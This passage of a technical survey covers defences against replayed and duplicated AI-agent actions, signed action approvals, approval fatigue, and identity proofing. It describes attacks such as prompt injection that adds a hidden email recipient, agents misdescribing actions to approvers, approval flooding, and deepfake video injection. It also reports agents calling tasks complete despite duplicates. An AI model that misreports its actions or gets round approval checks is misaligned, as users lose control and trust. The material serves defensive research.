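If the bank's reply gets lost after the third step, the slot stays "prepared". When the agent asks again, CapLease finds the existing record and sends the payment with the same key *k*. The bank recognises the key and returns the original receipt without paying again.

Three separate counts must stay within the permitted number. *N*<sub>issue</sub> is the number of uses that CapLease makes available, *N*<sub>admit</sub> is the number that it lets a program start, and *N*<sub>effect</sub> is the number of payments that happen:

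*N*<sub>issue</sub> ≤ *b*, *N*<sub>admit</sub> ≤ *b*, *N*<sub>effect</sub> ≤ *b*

Each limit prevents a different kind of double payment. Without a limit on issuing tokens, Chris's agent gets a second token, as in the opening example. With only that limit, two copies of the agent could present the same token at once and both start a payment. The atomic change to "prepared" prevents this because only one copy can succeed. But a single admitted payment can still happen twice if the program crashes after the bank pays, then restarts and sends the payment again.

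Chris can withdraw his authorisation while the slot is "issued", but not once it is "prepared", because the payment may already be on its way. If his agent passes the task to a helper, the helper's permitted uses come out of the same *b*.

### Why the receiving service must recognise repeats

CapLease controls its own ledger but not the bank's, so it can enforce the limit on effects only if the bank cooperates. The key *k* is an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and return the first result instead of acting again. A plain nonce check would reject the repeated request without telling the agent whether the first payment had succeeded.

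An agent can't always avoid the problem by checking the account before it tries again. Li proves this by comparing two situations. In one, the network has lost the first payment request for good. In the other, the request is merely delayed and will take effect after a time δ. Both times the agent sees a timeout and then an account with no payment. Suppose it always completes a missing payment within a time *T*, and a finished payment takes up to λ to appear in the account. The agent will pay twice in the second situation whenever:

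δ > *T* + λ

Until the agent pays again, it can't tell the two situations apart. If it never pays again, it avoids a duplicate, but the payment is never made if the network lost the first attempt. Asking a person who can find out what happened also works, provided that person can see requests still in transit.

In Li's tests, six leading models almost never repeated an action after a lost confirmation, but they repeated it in 56% of runs when the request was delayed. Waiting helped when the delay was short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking completed the action exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour did so in only 84%.

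Li then let the agents attach an idempotency key to every action that a retry would otherwise have repeated. Across four models, duplicates after delayed requests fell from 61% to 9%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

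A key's description can also lead a model to choose the wrong one. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key for a timed-out tool call and a useless one. Luna retried with the valid key in 10 of 40 trials when they described the useless one as a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 when they described it as an "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. The study covered only four simulated software tasks, but it supports having ordinary code attach the key, as CapLease does.

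Many programs automatically resend a request after a timeout, before the model receives any error. Automatic retries without a key reduced the share of runs in which Li's agents acted exactly once from 72% to 50%. The user may never notice a duplicate, since agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained one.

In Li's sandbox, only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed an idempotency key accepted one, and Li thinks many real services are no better. With a service that doesn't accept keys, CapLease can still ensure that only one program starts the action. But if that program crashes at the wrong moment, its operator has to choose between risking a repeat of the action and risking that it never happens.

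### Single-use grants

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, set out to solve a different problem, which is how an agent can use a password or API key without ever holding it. A program called the custodian stores the secret in encrypted form. To use it, the agent needs a grant:

1. The agent proposes an exact operation, such as a transfer of 500 dollars to Dana.
2. The custodian creates a random value *r* and sends it to Chris's device with the operation.
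3. The device shows Chris the operation. If he approves, it signs H(label, *r*, H(operation)).
4. The device sends the custodian a grant, which contains the signature and a key for unlocking the secret.
5. The custodian deletes *r* from its list, checks the signature, carries out the operation and returns only the result to the agent.

The custodian deletes *r* before the other checks, so even a failed attempt uses it up. If the agent changes the recipient after Chris has signed, the hash no longer matches and the custodian refuses. The operation also includes a permitted number of uses, which can be 1 for a payment or unlimited for reading an inbox, but each new grant has its own limit.

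*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* compares this protocol with CapLease and with three systems, Progent, PACT and AIRGuard, that decide whether an agent may take an action at all. The table gives the share of 282 test cases in which each system did not prevent the failure.

| System | Unauthorised first action | Details changed after approval | New token for the same authorisation | Same token used twice |
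|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Progent | 11% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CapLease with a permission check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 100% result probably makes SUDP look worse than it is, because the test assumes that one earlier confirmation can lead to a second grant. This could happen if a program signs grants on Chris's behalf, which Yu and colleagues allow. If Chris signs every grant himself, a second payment requires a second signature. He might still sign, because his agent would tell him that the first payment had not gone through.

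### An ordinary ledger works equally well

CapLease gives the paying program a signed document that lists the action, the confirmation and the limits. The researchers also built a simpler version, the server ledger, which keeps this information on the server and gives the program only an authenticated reference to the record. It matched CapLease in every comparison of replay protection. The protection therefore comes from the permanent record, so an organisation could get it from a conventional database without adopting a new kind of token. The signed document may still be useful when separate programs need to read the limits themselves.

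To test recovery, the researchers killed and restarted the software at twelve points in the process, over 12,000 runs. When the receiving service honoured the key, no used authorisation became available again and no action happened twice. With a service that ignored the key, duplicate actions occurred, as expected from the third limit. The ledger steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

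The guarantee still depends on information from other programs. When the researchers wrongly labelled actions with real consequences as "read-only", 97% of 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action. CapLease's proof also assumes that nobody restores the ledger from an old backup, and AuthGuard-R's registry depends on the same assumption.

Blocking a repeated or unsafe action can leave the agent's task unfinished. Of 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed 9 when the system refused actions without explanation, 37 when it gave a structured explanation, and 55 when it also gave guidance on using the reason to make a new plan. In a separate set of tests, all 97 harmless actions succeeded, so blocking seems to disrupt mainly tasks in which something has already gone wrong.

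### Payment mandates

The same problem affects payments made by shopping agents. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, uses signed authorisations called mandates. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) found that the first version of AP2 required a valid signature and an expiry time, but no record of which mandates an agent had already used. It also left each deployment to check that a mandate had reached the intended merchant. Someone who found a mandate in a debugging log could therefore reuse it or take it to another merchant.

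Lan and colleagues, who work at eBay, propose a verifier between the agents and the merchants. Each mandate contains a nonce and a hash of the circumstances in which it is valid:

context = SHA-256(task, agent, merchant, scope)

The verifier recalculates this hash from the actual request and rejects the mandate if the two differ. It then looks up and records the nonce in one atomic step. In simulated attacks, the nonce alone stopped repeated use with the same merchant but not use with a different one, while the context hash alone stopped use with a different merchant but not repeated use with the same one. Together they stopped every attack. A verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped none. Since these are fixed rules, the perfect score mostly confirms that the code follows them. The more useful findings are that both checks are necessary and that they add little time.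 At 10,000 requests a second, the two together took about 1.2 milliseconds, less than half the time needed to check the signature.

The published procedure has the same weakness as Leong's gate, because it doesn't limit how far in the future a timestamp can be. A mandate dated ten minutes ahead would work again after 60 seconds, when the verifier deletes its nonce.

This kind of verifier also rejects a genuine retry after a lost confirmation. It stops copied mandates but would accept a new mandate with a new nonce, so it does not prevent semantic replay, in which an agent repeats an authorised action under a new mandate.

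Version 0.2 of AP2, from April 2026, adds protection against replay. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) explains that a closed mandate now authorises one specific purchase. It contains a hash of the merchant-signed order, and merchants and payment companies must reject it if they have seen it before. The new version also lets an agent buy things while its owner is away. Chris signs an open mandate that sets limits, and his agent later signs closed mandates with its own key. According to AP2's specification, the limits let whoever checks a purchase confirm that it matches what the user intended.

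This arrangement brings back the problem from the opening example. If a confirmation gets lost, the agent can create a second order and sign a new closed mandate for it, which will have a valid signature and a new hash. Only the limits in the open mandate can stop the second purchase, and somebody has to add up all the purchases made under it. A spending limit may not be enough. If Chris allows 2,000 dollars in total, an accidental second purchase of 500 dollars is still within the limit, so he would also need to limit the number of purchases.

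Aviv and colleagues still list mandate replay among 48 threats to the new version. They score it 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 when several agents could use one mandate at the same time, both medium scores. They found no complete public deployment of AP2 to examine, so they ran their practical attacks on a test system they built.

### Old tool results accepted as new

An agent can also act wrongly because it receives an old result. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up order 1837 in one task. In a separate task, it should cancel order 2941, but a fault in the runtime delivers the earlier result, and the agent cancels order 1837. A signature on the result would not help, because the result is genuine and unaltered. The paper cites a real flaw of this kind in one of the Model Context Protocol's development kits, which could send one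 client's response to another client.

They tested eight models in three agent frameworks by delivering a real result from one task to another. Across seven kinds of work, such as email and banking, the agents made a lasting error in 64.9% of trials on average. The error rate varied little between frameworks but greatly between models. Claude Opus 5 made an error in 1.9% of trials and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 96.7%. The average was 98.9% on the full set of 19 kinds of work and four kinds of replay, but that figure comes only from GPT-5.5 in one framework.

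These rates might have been lower if the instructions had been neutral. In the email case that the paper quotes, the user practically encouraged the error by telling the agent that, if its own check was still running, it could act on an item that already appeared as approved.

Resistance to prompt injection did not protect the models. DeepSeek V4 Pro ignored every injected instruction in two kinds of work but acted on the wrong result in every trial, because an ordinary result contains no suspicious instruction. Telling the model about a change reduced errors but did not eliminate them. When GPT-5.5 received an old approval to share a file with a notice that the owner had revoked it, the error rate fell from 100% to 20%.

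Zhi and colleagues also tested three checks in a gateway:

- Call-ID binding attaches to each result the identifier of the tool call that produced it. The gateway delivers a result only if the agent is waiting for that call.
- One-shot tickets allow one change each, in one session. A replayed result comes with a ticket that is already spent or belongs to another session.
- World-state epochs give each file or order a version number, which goes up whenever its state changes. The gateway rejects an action based on a result with an older number.

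Each check reduced lasting errors to zero without blocking any legitimate action. Call-ID binding kept the old result from reaching the model. With the other two checks, the old result reached the model, which usually tried to act on it, but the gateway stopped the action.

A simpler check compared only the name of the file in the result with the file in the current task. It stopped the agent from sharing the wrong file, but when the old result concerned the right file, it let the agent share that file a second time in every trial. All of these defence tests used GPT-5.5 in a single framework, on email and file-sharing tasks.

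## Having a person approve one exact action

CapLease and similar ledgers count how often an agent uses one decision by Chris, so they need a reliable record of what he decided. Agent software usually gets this by pausing to ask him. Kodathala and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while the agent runs. They argue that an approval protects an action only under two conditions:

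- an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce the approval
- the approval covers exactly the action that runs.

Asking for approval in the agent's own chat fails the first condition. In one case from *Agents of Chaos*, an agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset, but both answers came from the stranger who had requested it.

The agent can't get a one-time code from Chris's phone, but the code isn't tied to a specific action. Once Chris types it into the chat, the agent can use it for something else. Approving a whole session has the same weakness. A less obvious mistake is to let the agent write the text on the approval screen. Chris then approves a description that may not match the tool call the software runs.

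### The European rule for payments

European payment law already contains the second condition. Banks must often ask for strong customer authentication, which means at least two independent kinds of evidence, such as a password and a phone. Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, part of a 2018 EU regulation, adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The bank must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Any change to either must invalidate the code.

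If Chris approves 500 euros for his accountant and malicious software changes the payee to Dana, the code no longer matches the payment and the bank refuses it. The bank must also protect the information on the customer's screen from tampering. When a customer approves several payments at once, the code covers the total amount and the list of payees.

The EU is replacing the law behind this rule. Member states' ambassadors approved the reform in April 2026, including a regulation that covers strong authentication (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). Sartor and Orban, in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026* (2026), expect that banks will have to comply from the first half of 2028.

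A person's approval of an agent's action has to cover every detail of the tool call. Amount and payee are enough to identify most payments, but an email can do harm through an attachment, an extra recipient or a sentence in the body.

### How a passkey signs an action

A passkey can provide an approval that the agent cannot produce, because the private key stays on Chris's phone. Websites use passkeys through a standard called WebAuthn, which W3C's *Web Authentication* defines. The current version dates from 25 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. An ordinary login works like this:

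1. The website sends a random challenge.
2. Chris unlocks the passkey with his fingerprint or a PIN.
3. The phone signs the challenge together with the website's address and some data about the phone's own check of Chris.
4. The website checks the signature with the public key that it stored when Chris registered.

In simplified form, the phone computes:

signature = Sign(private key; device data, SHA-256(challenge, web address))

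A login challenge has no meaning beyond being new. But the website chooses it, so it can build the challenge from the action that it wants Chris to approve:

*c* = SHA-256(label, *h*, approval number, nonce, *g*)

Here *h* is a hash of the action, so any change to the action invalidates the signature. As with other signed commands, the nonce prevents replay and the label stops anyone from using the signature for another purpose. The last item, *g*, is empty unless Chris also gives a standing permission for similar actions.

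The software must mark where each item ends before hashing them together. If it ran the items together, "12" and "3" would produce the same text as "1" and "23", and one signature could be valid for two different approvals.

Kodathala and colleagues credit this idea to earlier designs, including SUDP, the protocol for single-use grants. All of them are limited because the phone signs the challenge without displaying it, so Chris sees only what the approval page shows him. Even if the phone displayed the challenge, it would mean nothing to him because it is a hash.

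### One email through ASU

ASU (Agent Step-Up) is a gateway that Kodathala and colleagues published in October 2026. It adds approval of single actions, which was missing from *aiAuthZ*, a work by the same first author.

Suppose Chris asks his agent to email the March invoice to his accountant. A hostile web page has persuaded the agent to add a blind copy to a stranger. The email then goes through these steps:

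1. The agent sends the tool call to the gateway, with an explanation that reads "Sending the March invoice to the accountant."
2. The gateway puts the call into a standard form. It writes email addresses in lower case, labels each value with its type, and collects every recipient, including the hidden one. It adds Chris's identity, the session and an expiry time. It leaves out the agent's explanation.
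3. It computes *h*, the hash of this record.
4. Its policy requires approval for a new recipient, so it stores the record and gives the agent only an approval number.
5. Chris opens the approval page on his phone. The page comes straight from the gateway, which draws an approval card from the stored record. The card's title names both the accountant and the stranger.
6. If Chris approves, his phone signs *c*.
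7. The gateway checks the signature with Chris's public key and keeps it as a receipt.
8. The agent returns with the approval number. The gateway marks the approval as used, in one atomic step, and sends the stored email.

Chris can catch the extra recipient at the fifth step. If he approves a correct email and the agent then submits different details, the gateway refuses because their hash doesn't match. If the agent presents the approval number again, the gateway detects the reuse.

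The card's design matters because the agent still chooses the values on it. The gateway makes invisible characters visible, shortens long text with a warning, and separates names the agent chose from the gateway's own labels. It also shows each value's type, so that two different actions never produce the same card. The agent's explanation appears in a closed box marked as untrusted.

To avoid repeated questions, Chris can tick "allow similar". The gateway then writes a standing permission and includes its hash, *g*, in the challenge. The permission can let the amount vary up to a limit, and some free text can vary too, but the recipient, account, file path and web address must stay fixed. The permission has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses.

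Anyone with Chris's public key can check the receipt, so unlike one from *aiAuthZ*, it can settle a dispute before an outsider.

### What the proof assumes

Kodathala and colleagues checked ASU with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol over an unlimited number of sessions. In their model, the attacker controls the agent, chooses every tool call and sees every signature. Tamarin proved that an action can run only if Chris approved it beforehand and that each approval leads to at most one execution. The first result depends on three assumptions, and the researchers removed each in turn to see what would fail.

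| Assumption | What fails without it | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Chris decides from the card and ignores the agent's explanation | He approves a harmless description, and a different action runs | The signature covers the action that runs |
| Only Chris can register his first passkey | The agent registers its own key in his name and approves its own actions | Each approval works once |
| The approval page shows the action that the phone signs | Chris sees one action and signs another | The receipt shows what the phone signed |

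The first assumption is about human behaviour, so it can't be proved. ASU supports the second by requiring a one-time registration token that reaches Chris separately from the agent, but someone must first make sure the token goes to the right person.

The third assumption fails if an attacker takes over the gateway's web page. The agent can't do that in this design, but the possibility of a takeover limits what a receipt proves in a dispute. After such an attack, Chris could truthfully say that his phone signed something he never saw.

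When the researchers deliberately removed the step that marks an approval as used, only the single-use property failed. When they replaced the passkey with a shared-key MAC, as in *aiAuthZ*, the protocol lost only its ability to prove an approval to outsiders. The model does not cover free text that a standing permission leaves unspecified.

### Results with simulated approvers and models

The tests of ASU used simulated approvers with assumed error rates, not human subjects. In 27,108 scripted trials, these approvers decided on requests from a compromised agent. Changing the action after approval and reusing an old approval both succeeded every time when approval covered only the session, but never succeeded against ASU. This result mainly confirms that the code works, since a hash either matches or it doesn't.

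Binding an approval to an action doesn't help if the approver agrees to the wrong action. To test this, Kodathala and colleagues had the agent misreport what it was doing in 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| What the approver sees | Approver compares the display with the task | Approver believes the agent's text |
|---|---|---|
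| Only the agent's description | 54% | 54% |
| Payee and amount | 5% | 18% |
| Full card with the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
| Full card without the explanation | 3% | 5% |

The remaining 3% came from actions that the policy allowed without a person's approval. The results in the table strongly support removing the agent's explanation, since the full card gave a trusting approver no protection when the explanation was present.

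Some products already send approval requests to a language model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 current models on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly unusual. The models caught 30% of the attacks from the agent's description alone and 98% from the card. Every model caught more from the card, and the weakest caught 90%.

In one attack, similar to the example of Chris's invoice, the agent emailed a report to the user's boss and secretly copied in a stranger. All 15 models approved the email when shown the agent's description of it, one of them because "The action matches the user's request exactly", but they all refused it when shown the card, which included the second recipient.

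The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they judged from the card, but none when they judged from the description. Of the 103 refusals, 88 objected to placeholder text that the researchers had used for the contents of messages. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%. The models made almost the same decisions with and without the agent's explanation, so they did not share the weakness of the trusting approver in the table.

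Flooding, in which an agent sends many requests in the hope that one gets through, remained effective. It always succeeded without limits and succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials with them. ASU allows one open card per session and locks the agent out after three refusals, but the attacker still gets a few chances. For example, an approver who overlooks one bad request in five will approve at least one of three with probability:

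1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

Using a separate phone added no measurable benefit in the tests. A trusted card on the agent's own computer gave the same result in 137 of 140 comparisons on the scripted attacks and in every comparison on AgentDojo. The other three differed because the computer version offered no standing permissions. But the attacker could never control the computer's display in these tests, so they could not have shown the main benefit of a separate phone. Malicious software like the Nx program runs on the same computer as the agent, and with enough access it could alter a card there or click "approve" itself.

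### Approvals in ten agent runtimes

Kodathala and colleagues also examined how ten widely available runtimes handle approval. They ran nine with a stand-in for the model and reviewed the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One runtime had no approval mechanism, and two had more than one. The audit left out Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor.

The most serious type of weakness let an action change after a person had approved it. The researchers could test eight mechanisms for this. Three, including those in OpenAI's Agents SDK and the Model Context Protocol's Python kit, always ran what the approver had seen. A fourth resisted changes made through its normal interface, but not changes made by someone who could write to its stored sessions. In the other four, another program or a stored history could change the action. One runtime still had the problem in versions newer than those an earlier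 report had listed as affected.

The second class was reuse. Five mechanisms kept the record of an approval's use only in the run's saved state. Restoring an earlier state therefore made the approval valid again, as in the *ACRFence* example of the employee who used a manager's approval twice.

None of the seven mechanisms tested for flooding limited the number of open requests. In five runtimes, a single model response could create 20 of them. The researchers judged that no runtime produced a signed record that an outsider could check.

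A careful developer can close several of these gaps, for example by giving each approval a nonce and an expiry time. The audit covers only the defaults, but many developers will probably use them.

Two designs outside the audit did better. The reference version of AP2, the payment protocol, resisted every attempt to change a signed purchase, though its sample approval screen could display two different payees identically. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit was the strongest outside design the researchers tested. It ties each approval to the whole action and allows that approval to be used only once, but leaves flood limits to the developer.

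### Backchannel authentication and FIDO's work on agents

Organisations can use an established standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), to let a person use one device to approve something that started on another. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines the standard. Curity's *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Flow* explains that the service contacts the login provider directly and immediately receives a transaction number. The provider then asks the person to log in and consent, usually on a phone.

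If Chris's agent can't reach his phone, CIBA meets the first condition for a useful approval. Whether it meets the second depends on what Chris sees and what the approval covers. The request can include a short message. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity service, requires this message to be a readable statement of purpose. With an extension, the request can also list details such as the amount and payee.

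However, Kodathala and colleagues point out that the requesting service supplies these details. If the agent writes them, Chris is again approving the agent's description. After he consents, the provider issues a bearer token instead of a signature by Chris over the action. The service that receives the token must therefore check that the action it runs is the one he saw. CIBA is easier to adopt than ASU because login providers already offer it, but it leaves this check to the developer.

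The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced in April that it would develop standards for agents. One working group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, covers how people delegate actions to agents. Another, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, covers payments, starting from AP2 and from Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's format for recording what a customer authorised.

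The plans address the first condition by letting people authorise agents through phishing-resistant methods, without sharing their credentials with the agent. They address the second by aiming to restrict agents to approved actions. But the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes specifications that are still in development. In September, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, still listed these mechanisms as future work in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). Developers can't yet buy a product that follows a finished FIDO standard for approving agents' actions.

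### Approval fatigue

The best argument for asking a person is that fixed rules can't anticipate every legitimate request. In the banking test of *aiAuthZ*, the gateway stopped a genuine payment because the recipient was new. An approval step would have let the customer allow it. In ASU's tests with simulated approvers, the agent completed all 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, with an average of 0.75 approval requests per task.

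Approving each action can be much more tiring in real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically, a setting some people switch on because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not explain what the action would do, for example because it showed a command to run a script but not the script's effects. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust in the agent.

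People who approve an agent's actions one by one can miss overreach even in short sessions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, and participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those seven.

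Some of those approvals may have been sensible. People most often approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 allowed. Excluding that call, the approval rate falls to 32%. But 12 of the 34 also let the agent read private messages that it did not need.

Yan tested whether people block more unrequested actions if they set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Those who set rules blocked about 40%, compared with 60% for those who decided each time. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan later added people to the rule-setting group without random assignment, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one.

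More informative approval requests seem to help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions. Half of the requests were harmful. The table shows the volunteers' results with four kinds of approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
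|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Each screen had only 20 users, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance. The adjusted estimate of that difference was 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. The drop from the first screen to the last is much larger, but the better screen took twice as long to read. If Chris sees 50 requests a day, the extra 17 seconds per request add about 14 minutes.

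Hossain and colleagues also describe a danger that exact approval does not remove. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but a hostile note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report and ask to send that instead. The recipient and file name are correct, so a card like ASU's could look harmless. The reviewer also needs to know what went into the file, which the consequence screen in the last row of the table shows by tracing each file back to its sources.

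The program behind that screen can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with 120 attacks on each of two agents, this reduced harmful actions from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. This suggests using fixed rules where they suffice and asking a person only about the rest.

Kodathala and colleagues reached a similar result in a simulation where each request made the user more likely to approve the next one. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the gateway never requested approval, 35% when it requested approval for everything, and 31% when it did so only for amounts and new payees. The ranking changed with the assumed level of fatigue, so the small advantage of requesting approval less often is uncertain.

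A refusal, like an approval, covers only one exact action. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that an agent may look for another way to do what the user has just denied. This is useful if Chris objected only to the method, but not if he objected to the purpose. The gateway therefore has to check the agent's next attempt as well.

People may catch fewer attacks in practice than in these studies, where participants should have refused between a third and half of the requests. Chris might see hundreds of harmless cards before the first bad one, and by then he may have stopped reading them.

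## Verifying that a real, identified person is behind a request

The checks described so far show that a command or an approval came from whoever holds a key, but not that Chris registered that key. The proof of ASU, the approval gateway, assumes that nobody else can register Chris's first passkey. If Dana convinces a hospital that she is Chris and registers her own passkey, her signatures will all be valid and the hospital will show her his medical records.

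### What "verified user" can mean

A service that calls a user "verified" may have established any of four things. Each needs different evidence and suits different kinds of data.

| Claim | Usual evidence | What it leaves open | Where it is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the same account holder as before | A passkey, or a password and a phone | The holder's real name | Data the holder put there, such as notes or past orders |
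| This is a particular named person | An identity document matched to the person's face | Who is using the account today | Records that others keep under that name, such as medical, tax or credit files |
| This is some human being | A personhood credential | Which human being | Limits such as one vote or one free account per person |
| A human is present now | A button press or live face check in answer to a new request | Whether the person understood the request | An extra check just before a service opens its most sensitive records |

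Chris's hospital must confirm once that the account belongs to the Chris in its files, then check at each visit that the same account holder has returned. A shop that only shows him his past orders doesn't need his legal name, and asking for it would increase the amount of personal data the shop could lose.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US government's standards institute, rate these two checks on separate scales. The identity assurance level describes how thoroughly a service established who someone is, and the authentication assurance level describes how reliably it recognises that person later. A high level on one scale doesn't guarantee a high level on the other. For example, an account under a pseudonym can have the highest authentication level.

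### Authentication levels and replay

NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* sets these requirements for logins:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person needs | A password is enough | Two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a phone | A hardware key that nobody can copy, with a password, PIN or fingerprint |
| Resistance to replay | Not required | Required | Required |
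| Resistance to fake websites | Not required | The service must offer it | Required |
| New login due after | 30 days | 24 hours, or 1 hour without activity | 12 hours, or 15 minutes without activity |

US federal agencies must use at least level 2 when they put personal information online, so a password alone is not enough. NIST does not count passwords as replay-resistant, because the same password works every time. An encrypted connection protects a password on its way to the hospital, but malicious software can record it as Chris types.

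Level 2 requires two kinds of evidence, but only one has to resist replay, so a password with a one-time code qualifies. If Dana copies the code after Chris has used it, the hospital will reject it. But if he types it into her fake hospital website, she can enter it on the real one within seconds. A passkey prevents the second attack too, because it is tied to the real site's address. But passkeys that sync between a phone and a laptop don't qualify for level 3, because their keys have to leave the hardware.

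### Identity proofing, from document to credential

Identity proofing means checking evidence that a person is who they claim to be before giving them a credential. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sorts the evidence into three grades. An employee card is "fair", a driving licence is usually "strong", and a passport with a digitally signed chip is "superior". Assurance level 1 requires one piece of any grade. Levels 2 and 3 require either one fair and one strong piece, two strong pieces, or one superior piece. At level 3, a trained staff member must also supervise the process, either in person or over video at a secure kiosk. The identity service must also keep a biometric sample, such as a facial image.

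Suppose Chris goes through level 2 at home, with his driving licence as strong evidence and his phone account as fair evidence:

1. He photographs the licence. The identity service checks that it looks genuine and compares his name, date of birth and licence number with a reliable outside source.
2. He enters a code that the service has sent to his phone. The code works once and expires within ten minutes.
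3. He takes a picture of his face, and software compares it with the photo on the licence.
4. Software checks that the face belongs to a living person in front of the camera, and is not a printed photo or a mask.
5. He registers a passkey, which the service links to his verified name. It then sends a notice to his confirmed address, so that he would find out if somebody else had done all this in his name.

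If Chris registers the passkey in a later session, the service must first confirm that the same person has come back. Otherwise Dana could wait until he had proved his identity and then register her own passkey. The service can compare the person's face with the earlier picture or ask for a single-use code from the first session.

NIST limits how often the automated checks may fail in testing. The document check may accept at most 1 in 10 fake documents, and the face comparison may match at most 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people. The live-face check must let through fewer than 7% of attempts with masks, photos and similar objects. A good product may do much better than these minimum requirements.

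The strict limit on face matching gives less protection than it seems to, because Dana can choose which check to attack. If she steals Chris's real licence, the document is genuine and she has to get past the face checks. But if she forges a licence with his details and her own photo, her face matches the photo and she really is a living person. The comparison with outside records also succeeds, because she copied his true details. Only the document check and the phone code are left to stop her. If a tenth of forgeries pass and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets past the document check is:

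1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.65

NIST therefore requires identity services to monitor for fraud, and recommends looking for many attempts from one device and checking whether someone has recently moved the applicant's phone number to a new device. Superior evidence gives better protection because the service checks the issuer's digital signature, which Dana can't forge. NIST doesn't accept knowledge of a Social Security number as evidence of identity, so the number that the agent Jarvis gave away would not have been enough to pass, though it could have made a forgery more convincing.

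### Generated faces and injected video

The 7% limit applies to objects that an attacker holds in front of a real camera. In an injection attack, Dana's software replaces the camera's output with a generated video of Chris. NIST warns that all kinds of remote proofing, including video calls with trained staff, are vulnerable to this in some way. Comparing faces doesn't prevent it, since a good forgery looks like Chris. A live-face check makes the attack harder because the forged face also has to blink or turn convincingly, but NIST considers even this insufficient.

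Identity services must therefore look for signs that the video did not come from a real camera, such as a virtual camera program or a phone with its security restrictions removed. They must also analyse the images for traces of forgery. On a video call, staff must ask the applicant to do something unpredictable, such as passing an object between the camera and their face. NIST recommends, but does not require, signed evidence from the device that the camera is genuine.

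NIST sets no maximum error rate for detecting forged and injected video. An identity service must test its detection software and record how many forgeries it misses, but it only has to show those figures to organisations that rely on it and ask for them. It must publish its results for face matching and document checks, so the public can learn more about how it handles ordinary impostors than deepfakes. A good detection rate covers only the forgeries used in the test, and the same software may miss video made by a newer generator.

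When disclosing a record would do lasting harm, this is a good argument for proofing in person at level 3, where staff can look at the applicant directly and check for putty or glue. Proofing at a kiosk with staff on video is a reasonable compromise, because the identity service controls the camera.

### People the checks turn away

Strict checks also reject honest people. NIST allows the document check to reject up to 1 in 10 genuine documents and the face comparison to reject up to 1 in 100 genuine applicants. If a service only just met both limits and the errors were independent, the share of honest applicants it rejected at the first attempt would be:

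1 − (0.9 × 0.99) = 0.109

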